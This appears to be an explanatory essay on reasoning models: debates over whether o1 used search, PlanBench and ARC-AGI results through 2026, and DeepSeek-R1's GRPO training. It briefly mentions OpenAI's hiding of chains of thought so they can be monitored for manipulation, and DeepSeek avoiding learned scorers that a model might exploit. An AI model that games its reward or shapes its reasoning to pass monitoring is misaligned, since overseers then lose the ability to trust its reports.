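| Best of 1,000 samples, as ranked by a learned scorer | not given | not given | 93% |

Majority voting, the older way to spend more computation on a question, added about four points to the score of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. A single attempt by o1 scored 61 points higher than a majority vote over 64 attempts by GPT-4o. These GPT-4o figures come from the appendix; the main text lists its score as 12%.

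The 93% comes from a simple kind of explicit search, much like the one that used the GSM8K verifier in 2021. OpenAI did something similar at a programming olympiad, where a version of o1 with extra training wrote many candidate programs for each problem. A selection procedure chose 50 of them to submit, using test cases and a learned scorer. This earned 213 points, against an average of 156 for a random choice. OpenAI therefore used scorers to choose among o1's outputs, but outsiders couldn't tell whether something similar also ran inside a "single" sample.

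OpenAI did not disclose o1's size, its training problems, the exact reward, the learning algorithm or how it had varied test-time compute for the second graph. It also hid the chains of thought. Users paid for these tokens but saw only a summary written by the model. One reason OpenAI gave was competitive advantage. Another was that it might want to monitor the raw text for problems such as manipulation, which would work only if it didn't train the model to make that text look acceptable. OpenAI did publish several of o1-preview's chains of thought as examples, and outsiders read them closely.

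### Three processes called search

Much of the confusion came from people using the word "search" for three different processes. The difference can be seen in the problem of making 24 from 2, 5 and 14, using each number once and ordinary arithmetic.

In explicit search, a program outside the model controls the process. Suppose the task is to make 24 from 2, 5 and 14. The program prompts the model for several possible first steps and gets 14 + 5 = 19, 14 − 2 = 12 and 2 × 5 = 10. A scorer, usually a second network, estimates how promising each one is, say 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5. The program drops the first, prompts the model to continue from the other two, and gets 12 + 5 = 17 and 10 + 14 = 24. It returns the attempt that reached 24 and discards the rest, so the model does not have to identify 17 as a wrong answer.

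Search within one chain of thought needs no such program. The model writes that 14 − 2 is 12, but that 12 + 5 is only 17 and 12 × 5 is 60. It then writes that this isn't working and tries 2 × 5, which is 10 and makes 24 when added to 14. It has tried some of the same branches, but in a single text. The dead end stays in that text, and the model has to recognise it without help. It may instead accept 17, or stop before it reaches the right branch.

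Exploration during training is a search that happens before any user asks a question. The training program has the model attempt this problem, and thousands of others, many times. Suppose 13 of 16 attempts end in a wrong number, one reaches 24 because it starts with 2 × 5 by luck, and two reach 24 after going wrong and turning back. Reinforcement learning changes the model to make the three successful texts more likely, including the two that turn back. When a user later asks a new question, the changed model can write one answer without anything comparing it to alternatives.

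A system can combine all three. The 93% score came from a trained model whose 1,000 samples could each contain false starts, and a scorer that chose among them. The dispute was about what produced the 74% score.

### Rival guesses

Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell University, gave a lecture on the possibilities that autumn, with slides by him and Daniel Ritter. Drawing on published research, conversations with experts and rumours, Rush and Ritter, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, listed four "suspects":

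| Suspect | How the model learns | Explicit search when answering |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | It writes many chains of thought and trains on those that reach correct answers | Not needed |
| Process rewards | A scorer rates each step and guides the model towards better ones | Possible, but the model could learn to rate its own steps |
| Search, as in AlphaZero | A guided search finds good chains of thought, and both the model and the scorer learn from the results | Possible |
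| Learning to correct | It trains on failed attempts joined to successful corrections | Not needed |

STaR and ReST-EM use guess and check. Rush and Ritter liked the method's simplicity but saw no evidence that it taught a model to plan or correct itself, and they considered it an inefficient way to search. Process rewards, which score intermediate steps, use computation better. They could also explain a passage in which o1-preview quotes a possible answer and then writes, "Is that a good explanation? Hmm." The model may have learned to do this scoring itself and been rating its own steps in writing.

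The AlphaZero option would bring tree search from board games to text. In one standard version, the program picks the next step to explore by computing, for each candidate,

*w* / *n* + α √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the program has tried this step, *w* is how many of those tries succeeded, and *N* is the total number of tries from the current position. The first term is higher for steps that have worked more often, the second is higher for steps that the program has hardly tried, and α sets the balance between them. With α = 1 and 16 tries so far, a step that succeeded in 6 of 12 tries scores 0.98, while one that succeeded in 1 of 4 scores 1.08. The program therefore explores the less successful step next, in case its poor record was bad luck. Rush and Ritter noted that this approach had already had a major success in games. But it is complicated, keeping many half-finished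 texts open takes a lot of computing resources, and OpenAI's own comments suggested that o1 did not use it.

Learning to correct mistakes would give base models what Razied had said they lacked. One version trains the model on the record of a tree search, including dead ends, written as a single text. But the model may learn to ignore the deliberately included mistakes, or they may not resemble its own. *o1 a technical primer* considers this option unlikely because OpenAI's researchers had said that nobody designed the self-correction. It places o1 "solidly within the existing LLM paradigm" on the grounds that the innovation was mainly in the data and training rather than the architecture.

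Kambhampati thought o1 was more like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) give his guess in full in an appendix to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Strawberry was o1's code name). They imagine a system called "GPTGo", in which a move is a whole chain of thought. During training, problems with known answers show which moves lead to success, and the system learns a value for each kind of move. When a user asks a question, the system may try several continuations, refine its value estimates and then choose a continuation.

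They thought calling such a system a language model was a bit like the puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, which keeps its name while people replace every plank. They acknowledged that OpenAI had mentioned only a long chain of thought. They were unsure whether the tokens billed to a user reflected all the computation or only the selected chain of thought.

The assumption that o1 used search remained common for months. In December, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), an academic roadmap for reproducing o1, treated search as one of four components, along with the starting model, the reward and reinforcement learning.

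### Lambert's change of mind

Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3 at the Allen Institute and writes the newsletter Interconnects, first believed that o1 used explicit search and then abandoned the idea. In the newsletter's September post *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1*, he guessed that the model wrote several candidates for each reasoning step, rated them itself and continued from the best.

He had three main reasons. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, though he thought the model was no larger than GPT-4o, so he reasoned that the price had to reflect extra computation. The test-time graph seemed to require a setting that OpenAI could adjust, such as the number of candidates per step. The published chains of thought showed the model repeatedly re-examining its reasoning, whereas ordinary language models tended to stick to a mistake once they had made it.

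None of these reasons is very strong. A company can charge far more than its costs, and the self-questioning is also what search within one chain of thought would look like. The graph was the best of the three, and Lambert dealt with it in December, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024). He credited Hamish Ivison and Dylan Patel with helping him see how OpenAI could have drawn it without any search:

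1. Ask the model each exam question many times in the ordinary way.
2. For each answer, record how many tokens the model wrote and whether it was correct.
3. Sort the answers into bins by length.
4. Plot the accuracy in each bin against the computation used.

If longer answers are more often correct, the curve rises even though nobody has controlled how long the model thinks. Lambert illustrated this with a hypothetical diagram because he did not have o1's token counts for the exam.

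He said that each question needs enough answers in the sample because models tend to write more on harder questions, which can distort the relationship between length and accuracy. Suppose that short answers to an easy question are right 90% of the time and long ones 95%, while for a hard question the figures are 10% and 40%. If nine in ten short answers are to the easy question and nine in ten long answers are to the hard one, overall accuracy falls from 82% for short answers to 45.5% for long ones, even though longer answers are more accurate on both questions. Giving the two questions equal weight at each length changes the figures to 50% and 67.5%, so accuracy rises with length.

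Even then, the curve doesn't show that making the model write more would help, because the answers that happen to be long may differ in other ways. OpenAI may also have had a way to control the length directly without search. For example, a program can cut off a chain of thought at a chosen length, or add the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop. Either way, the published graph is consistent with a model that writes one text at a time.

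Lambert now thought that all of o1's search took place during training. He had some evidence from his own work on Tülu 3. When the team left RLVR running well past the point where it was useful, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain of thought. This suggests that rewards for correct answers alone can produce some self-checking. Lambert still suspected that OpenAI gave its model more help by having other models find where a failed attempt went wrong and write a better next step.

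### What OpenAI's staff said

OpenAI's public statements mostly supported Lambert's second view. Its announcement called o1 "a new large language model", and OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), published in December, used the same term and said the company trained o1 with reinforcement learning. In a developer Q&A that Lambert had cited in September, an OpenAI representative said o1 was a model, not a system.

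Three members of the o1 team gave more detail in a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Lightman had not expected an autoregressive language model to backtrack. Then a newly trained model outscored all the team's specialised mathematics systems, and he read chains of thought in which it wrote that it was stuck and took a step back. Brown said the team had long discussed how to enable such behaviour, and that backtracking and self-correction emerged after they decided to let the model think for longer, at least as a baseline. He contrasted this with AlphaGo's tree search, which worked for Go but would not have worked for poker.

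In December, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1. OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese then said that the o models were still "just" large language models, though with true reinforcement learning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*. Chollet nevertheless explained o3 as a kind of search.

OpenAI was keeping secrets and had a product to sell, so its statements alone shouldn't settle the matter. But they came from several people, agreed with each other, and fit the published chains of thought. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe for a comparable model that didn't use tree search, which DeepSeek had tried and failed to make work. This shows that o1's scores can be explained without hidden search, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI used none.

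### PlanBench

Kambhampati's group had been testing language models on its planning benchmark, PlanBench, since 2022. About a week after o1's release, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported results for o1-preview. (LRM stands for "large reasoning model".) The main test was 600 Blocks World problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 steps to solve. The group also used a disguised version, in which "pick up" becomes "attack" and one object "craves" another instead of sitting on top of it.

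| Test | o1-preview | Earlier language models |
|---|---|---|
| 600 ordinary problems | 97.8% | 62.6% at best |
| The same problems, disguised with unrelated words | 52.8% | under 5% |
| The same problems, disguised with random strings | 37.3% | 0% |
| 110 longer problems, 20 to 40 steps | 23.6% | not given |
| 100 unsolvable problems, share recognised | 27% | generally 0% |

The disguised problems are the most relevant test of Kambhampati's claim that language models retrieve plans rather than make them. The version with unrelated words had been public for some time and could have been in o1's training data, so the group made new versions with random strings. o1's score fell again, to 37.3%, but was still far above zero. Earlier models had failed even with help. GPT-4 reached only 10% when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised words back into blocks.

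o1-preview did badly on the longer problems even though they were not disguised. LeCun's formula alone doesn't explain this. If a 10-step plan succeeds 97.8% of the time and every step is equally likely to fail, a 30-step plan should succeed about 94% of the time (0.978³). o1-preview solved 23.6% of the longer problems, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. These problems had up to 20 blocks, so each step may have been harder to get right. The group also noticed that the number of hidden tokens levelled off as problems grew, and suspected that OpenAI had capped it, which might have lowered the scores.

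On the unsolvable problems, o1-preview wrote a complete but impossible plan 54% of the time and returned an empty plan in another 19% of cases. With random strings, it also declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. It sometimes defended its mistakes, in one case arguing that block A was "on" block C because A was on B and B was on C.

o1-preview was also expensive, at $42.12 per hundred problems compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems in every version, taking about a quarter of a second for each on a personal computer. A later version of the study, *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), added a case study in which other ways of using more computation did just as well as o1 at the same cost.

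Much of o1-preview's difficulty seems to have been in checking its plans. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam and colleagues connected it to a program that tests each plan, reports any illegal move and sends the plan back for revision. Within seven rounds, the combined system solved 98.2% of the longer problems. The same setup raised o1-preview's score from 12.7% to 43.6% on Sokoban, a harder puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid.

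Later reasoning models have done much better without such help. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocks World problems with up to 477 blocks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, while the best conventional planner solved 234. When random strings replaced all the names in the tasks, Gemini still solved 231. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI did not train as a reasoning model, solved 20 tasks with the original names and none with the random strings.

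Gemini's chains of thought showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the disguise, so memory may have helped there. In the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks with the disguise than without it. Conventional planners are still far cheaper to run, and the models can still fail on large problems. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro could write the shortest possible plan for some problems with over 100 blocks to place, but it solved only about 58% of the problems in that series.

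In their first paper on o1, Valmeekam and colleagues called it "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs." They described it as an approximate reasoner and earlier models as approximate retrievers. This was a big concession from Kambhampati, a coauthor, who had said that training a model on planning problems would only turn planning into retrieval. Akkaya of OpenAI also called o1 "fundamentally different" from the usual language models.

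But his group's argument relied partly on the GPTGo guess. OpenAI had confirmed the reinforcement learning, but o1 probably had no procedure for selecting among chains of thought. Without one, o1 was a language model that had been trained differently and wrote much longer answers. Its scores on the disguised problems are still a reason to think that something important had changed, and they are harder to reconcile with Kambhampati's original position if no separate search program produced them.

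## o3 and the ARC puzzles, December 2024 onward

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 with a score of 75.7% on ARC, a set of puzzles François Chollet designed to test whether a system can adapt to unfamiliar tasks. Chollet had said that success of this kind would change his mind about language models. The result changed his mind at least about o3, which he no longer considered an ordinary language model.

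### How the puzzles work

An ARC puzzle gives the solver up to four pairs of grids made of coloured squares. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. For example, the rule might be to keep only the largest shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two guesses to get the whole output right.

Chollet wrote 1,000 of these puzzles by hand to measure how well a solver handles something new. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with "skill at tasks that can be prepared for in advance". The rules rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and position, so reading more shouldn't help much, and remembering one puzzle's solution shouldn't solve the next. Chollet published 800 of the puzzles and kept 200 back. Half of those form a "semi-private" set for commercial models, which run on the companies'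 own computers.

GPT-3 scored 0% on the ARC puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. A program that uses no AI and only tries combinations of simple grid operations can solve up to about half of the puzzles. So solving them doesn't strictly require intelligence, but GPT-4o was clearly missing something. In a 2024 contest, specialised programs raised the top score on the fully private set from 33% to 55.5%. The best of these programs were built around language models.

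### The December test

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the contest, tested o3 on the semi-private set before the announcement. Chollet reported the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024):

| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Tokens for all 100 puzzles | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |

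These costs are based on a later OpenAI price of $80 per million tokens. ARC Prize's earlier estimates were $20 and about $3,400. It had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. With only 100 puzzles, a score of 75.7% has a margin of error of about eight points, but luck can't plausibly explain the gap between that score and 5%.

OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles. When asked about this, its staff said that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that they hadn't done any work aimed at the test. Training on the puzzles wasn't cheating, because ARC Prize publishes them for that purpose. But ARC Prize did not test a version of o3 trained without them, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much they helped. o3 scored above the 80% that Chollet had named in June, but it did not clearly meet his other condition, that the model have no training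 aimed at the test.

### Chollet's explanation

Chollet still described language models as stores of small programs, but he thought o3 had gained the missing ability to combine stored programs into a new one. He described o3 as searching through possible chains of thought, each a set of plain-language instructions for solving the puzzle, and following one that seemed to work. He guessed that a second model guided the search by evaluating the candidates, somewhat as in AlphaZero.

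In the example with the shapes, one chain of thought might use the rule "keep the red shape", which fails if the shape in the second pair's output is blue. Another might use the rule "count the squares in each shape and keep the shape with the most". This second rule is a new program that combines the familiar operations of counting, comparing and copying.

Chollet had long recommended program search, but he saw two differences between o3 and his proposal. He wanted programs in a programming language, because a computer can run them and check whether they reproduce the example pairs. o3's instructions are in English, so a model has to evaluate them, and its evaluations may be wrong on unfamiliar puzzles. He also thought that o3 depended on chains of thought written or labelled by human experts, whereas AlphaZero had learned by itself.

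Ryan Greenblatt's contest entry was closer to the original proposal. Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and ran them on the example pairs to find the ones that worked. ARC Prize gave the score as 43%. This casts some doubt on Chollet's remark that nobody could get o3's results by giving GPT-4 more computation. Greenblatt did more or less that and got about halfway to o3's results, though with an outside program to check the answers.

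Chollet concluded that o3 "proves that architecture is everything", and he doubted whether it was a language model. This was a fair description if a separate search program ran o3, but the architecture may not have changed if o3 was one network writing one text at a time.

### Many attempts and a vote

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) gave a simpler account of the samples in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* As she understood it, OpenAI sent o3 the same prompt several times, independently, and submitted the most common answer.

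Voting and guided search succeed under different conditions. Suppose 30% of attempts at a puzzle give the correct grid and the rest give many different wrong ones. With 1,024 attempts, the correct grid is almost certain to get the most votes. But if half of the attempts make the same mistake, the wrong grid wins, and adding attempts makes that more certain. Greenblatt's method can succeed if just one of 2,048 programs is right, because it tests each program instead of counting votes. A guided search can also abandon a bad attempt early and use the computation elsewhere, whereas voting requires every attempt to be finished.

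With six attempts at each ARC puzzle, o3 used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, or 56,000 per attempt. With 1,024 attempts, it used 57 million, again 56,000 per attempt. The extra tokens therefore came from more attempts of the same length. Chollet argued that o3 used tens of millions of tokens on a puzzle because it had to explore an enormous number of paths, but the number of attempts could also explain the total. Using about 170 times as much computation raised the score by 12 points, or 1.6 points for each doubling, so most of o3's advantage over GPT-4o was already there with six attempts.

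This doesn't rule out a hidden search inside each attempt. But OpenAI's Nat McAleese had said the o models were just language models with reinforcement learning, and Nathan Lambert also thought Chollet was wrong about the tree search. Mitchell didn't take a side, though in a footnote to her post she calls o3 a system that incorporates a language model.

James Betker, a researcher at OpenAI, described o3's method in the blog post *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024) as brainstorming solutions and testing them. A model can do this within one chain of thought, without an outside program. On this reading, Chollet was wrong about the mechanism but right about the more important part of his account, that o3 composes new procedures while it answers.

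### Other reasoning models on the same puzzles

DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, in January 2025. R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning alone, while R1 also trained on human-written examples of reasoning. In ARC Prize's tests, reported in *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), R1-Zero scored 14% and R1 scored 15.8%. The examples made little difference here, so the dependence on human experts that Chollet had suspected was not a general feature of reasoning models. ARC Prize accepted this and called R1-Zero the more important model.

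In the same comparison, o1's score rose from 20.5% to 35% as its average output grew from 7,000 to 22,000 tokens per puzzle. ARC Prize listed o1 and both DeepSeek models as using no search but still listed o3 as using it. The best argument for this distinction was probably the gap between o1's 35% and o3's 75.7%. But o3 also wrote about two and a half times as much per attempt as o1 did at its highest setting, made six attempts at each puzzle, and had trained on ARC puzzles, all of which could help explain the gap.

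OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. The company told ARC Prize that this model was different from the one tested in December, had less computation available, and hadn't been trained directly on the puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort. At high effort, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score.

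Too many things changed at once to say what caused the fall from 75.7% to 53%. Still, 53% is about ten times GPT-4o's score, so direct training on ARC puzzles can't explain the whole improvement. Indirect exposure is likely, because the public puzzles are widely available online. ARC Prize noted that models writing a single chain of thought had clustered around 30% and speculated, without direct evidence, that o3 might use a better sampling technique.

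### Did the models find the intended rule?

Mitchell was impressed by o3's score, but she thought o3 broke some of the assumptions that had made ARC interesting. A solver was supposed to need little or no training on such puzzles, only a few examples of each rule, and preferably not much computation. She first called the 1,024 attempts "brute force" but withdrew the term because a trained network generates each attempt intelligently. She was more concerned about whether o3 had grasped the ideas behind the puzzles. A program that understands "largest shape" should be able to use that idea in a different puzzle or outside ARC, and a score on 100 puzzles can't show whether o3 can do this.

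She and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute tested this in 2025 with ConceptARC, an earlier set of simpler puzzles, each built around a basic concept. They asked models for both the output grid and the rule in words. When the grids were in text form, the best models matched people's accuracy. But their stated rules captured the intended idea much less often than people's did, and often relied on surface features that happened to give the right answer.

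For example, suppose a program converts the grid to text by replacing each colour with a digit. If the largest shape in every example also has the highest digit, "keep the highest digit" fits the examples as well as "keep the largest shape" does. It may even give the correct output for the test grid. A person looking at colours would not think of the digit rule.

When the models saw the puzzles as images, their accuracy fell sharply, but a substantial share of their rules still captured the intended idea. They often failed to carry out a rule they had stated correctly. Accuracy therefore understated the models' grasp of the puzzles when they were shown as images and overstated it in the other format. A model's stated rule may not be the one it used, which is a weakness of the method.

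Mikel Bober-Irizar had earlier argued that many failures come from misreading the grid. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, he enlarged puzzles by duplicating every row and column, which leaves the rule about as hard as before. OpenAI's o1-mini solved one puzzle at its original size but consistently failed the enlarged version. This suggests that low scores on ARC partly measure how well a model keeps track of long rows of digits. Low scores are therefore open to doubt, as high scores are after the shortcut study.

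### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released a second version of the test in March 2025. The format is the same, but the rules are more complicated, often with several interacting parts. Chollet had said in December that o3 might score under 30% on it even with a lot of computation, while a smart person could score over 95%. The released o3 scored 2.9% at medium effort.

Chollet concluded from this that o3 was a real advance but still far from general intelligence. But a low score on harder puzzles doesn't show that the model solved the easier ones by recall, because people also do worse when a rule has more parts.

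The scores then rose quickly. In December 2025, the startup Poetiq used its own prompts and code with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to reach 75% on the public puzzles, as reported in The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). One explanation, suggested by that headline, is that companies had optimised for the test. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), Chollet, Knoop and colleagues emphasised "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly improves a program for one puzzle. They also argued that reasoning models still did best where their training data covered the subject well. If so, a model can be well prepared for ARC-like puzzles without having seen the ones in the test.

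By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8%. Contest entries, which have to run offline, also improved. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry scored 91.25% on the private set, up from 24% a year earlier.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of small video games. The player gets a 64-by-64 grid and a list of possible actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. It has to find out what the actions do, guess what counts as winning and then win. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, and 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all of the games, while the leading models scored below 1%.

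In May, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a common failure in which a model correctly worked out an action's local effect but built a false picture of the game from it. This looked like good evidence for Chollet's view that models that had become good at static puzzles still couldn't cope with a new kind of task.

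OpenAI then found that part of the problem came from the test's harness, the program that connects the model to the game. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long, so the model had to work out the game again at each step. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with this harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarise old material. OpenAI estimated the average human tester's score at 48%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general settings like these, provided that they were not made for the test and were clearly reported along with the costs.

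A more elaborate harness made a much bigger difference. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write the rules of each game as a computer program, check its predictions against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games this way without retraining, though the researchers reran low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better result. This method is quite close to what Chollet had originally wanted, a language model that proposes programs and a computer that runs them.

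In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra no longer needed such a harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning. In one run with preserved reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. Astra also invented a compact notation for its notes, which recorded objects, their positions and the planned sequence of moves. With the harness that preserved reasoning, changing the reasoning setting to "none" lowered the score only to 96.7%, so a long chain of thought before each move can't have been essential.

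ARC Prize's *Results* shows how unevenly models moved from the puzzles to the games:

| Model, 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (September) | 94.5% | 72.9% | 3.3% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
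| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The harness still matters. Faisal gives standard-harness scores of 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What people infer from the new versions

The first version of ARC lasted five years, the second a little over one, and the third less than six months. People who think reasoning models have a general ability to handle new tasks can cite this, since each version was meant to expose what the previous generation of models lacked. The third version is the strongest evidence, because its games require exploration and the best models now play them more efficiently than most people.

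Chollet also expected the scores to rise. In February 2026, he predicted that models would master the games in about a year, or sooner if companies targeted them directly, as he thought they had with ARC-AGI-2. The table gives this some support. Inkling 2 Small solves more than four in five of the second version's puzzles but almost none of the games, so a high score on one format doesn't guarantee much on another. Companies don't disclose enough about their training to show how much of Astra's success came from practice on similar games. But practice can't explain all of the improvement, because GPT-5.6 improved enormously without any in the harness experiments.

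ARC Prize called Astra a step change but did not claim that it was general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version of the benchmark in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. In 2024, Chollet wrote that general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. The new tasks would depart from that standard, because inventing new ideas is hard for most people too.

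## DeepSeek-R1 publishes a recipe, January 2025

Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect o1 or o3, so the arguments about them depended on hints. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1-Zero and R1 for anyone to download, with a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that explained how it had trained them and reported scores close to o1's. In September, Nature published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a long supplement on the methods.

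R1 is the more polished model, but R1-Zero is the cleaner experiment, because it learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone.

### How GRPO works

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which its researchers had introduced in 2024. ("Policy" is the usual term in reinforcement learning for the model in training.) It repeats these steps:

1. The model writes a group of *G* answers to the same question.
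2. A program gives each answer *y*ᵢ a reward *r*ᵢ.
3. The program converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than the rest of its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

4. The program adjusts the model to increase

(1/*G*) Σ [ min(ρᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*ᵢ) − β*D*ᵢ ]

ρᵢ is the probability that the model now gives to answer *y*ᵢ, divided by the probability it gave when it generated the answer. The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε or above 1 + ε with the nearer limit. *D*ᵢ is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and β sets the penalty's strength.

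Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one answer had been correct, its advantage would have been 2.65. If all eight had been correct or all wrong, every reward would equal the mean, and the model would learn nothing from the question.

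Clipping matters when the program makes several updates with answers it collected earlier. If ε is 0.2 and a correct answer is now 1.3 times as likely as when the model wrote it, the formula caps the ratio at 1.2, so making the answer even more likely doesn't increase the objective. Lowering a wrong answer's probability below 0.8 times its old value doesn't increase it either. But if a wrong answer has become 1.3 times as likely, the minimum is the unclipped value, −0.75, and training still lowers the answer's probability.

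The penalty compares the model with the reference model, a frozen earlier copy. If *x* is the reference model's probability for an answer divided by the current model's, then

*D* = *x* − log *x* − 1

This is zero when the two models agree and about 0.19 when the current model finds the answer twice as likely. *DeepSeek-R1* lists the settings for a training run on a smaller model. In that run, β was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty did little to keep the final model close to the base model.

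PPO, the older algorithm, usually needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to predict the eventual reward of an unfinished answer. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation. DeepSeek also chose it because a model reasoning at length may later revise or contradict what it has written, so an unfinished answer is a poor guide to the result. The choice of algorithm probably wasn't decisive, because PPO, once carefully tuned, came close to GRPO in DeepSeek's own comparison.

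### R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning between two markers and then give an answer, but did not prompt it to check its work or try other approaches.

The rewards came from simple rules. A program checked the model's answers to mathematics problems against the known answers and ran its code against test cases. Another rule rewarded correct use of the markers. DeepSeek avoided learned scorers because the model might exploit them. It also left out mathematical proofs, which these rules couldn't check.

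On the 2024 AIME, R1-Zero's single-attempt score rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 71.0%, according to the January paper. In the later version, the final score is 77.9%. OpenAI had reported 74.4% for o1 in September 2024. With a majority vote among 64 attempts, R1-Zero scored 86.7%, compared with 83.3% for o1.

The improvement was largest on hard problems. On the hardest of the MATH dataset's five difficulty levels, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. Some test problems could have been in the pretraining text, so DeepSeek also tested R1 on the 2025 AIME, which came out after its training. R1 solved 75% and o1 solved 80%, while GPT-4o solved 2 of 15 problems on average, a gap that memorised answers can't explain.

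R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, though the reward didn't depend on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000.

The most famous example came from an intermediate version of R1-Zero that was solving an equation with nested square roots. After squaring both sides twice to get a fourth-degree equation, the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and started again from the original equation. DeepSeek presented this "aha moment" as evidence that a model can develop problem-solving strategies if researchers just give it the right incentive.

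The change in length is relevant to LeCun's objection that language models spend the same computation on every token, however hard the question. DeepSeek tested R1 on 366 competition problems from 2024. R1 used fewer than 7,000 reasoning tokens on the easy ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest, and solved 61.8% overall. GPT-4o solved 24.7% and wrote 711 tokens on average. Taking a majority vote among 16 GPT-4o answers hardly improved its score, although they totaled more than 11,000 tokens, compared with R1's average of 8,793. R1's advantage therefore came from how it used the extra text. Later steps in a single chain of thought can build on or correct earlier ones, which isn't possible across separate attempts.

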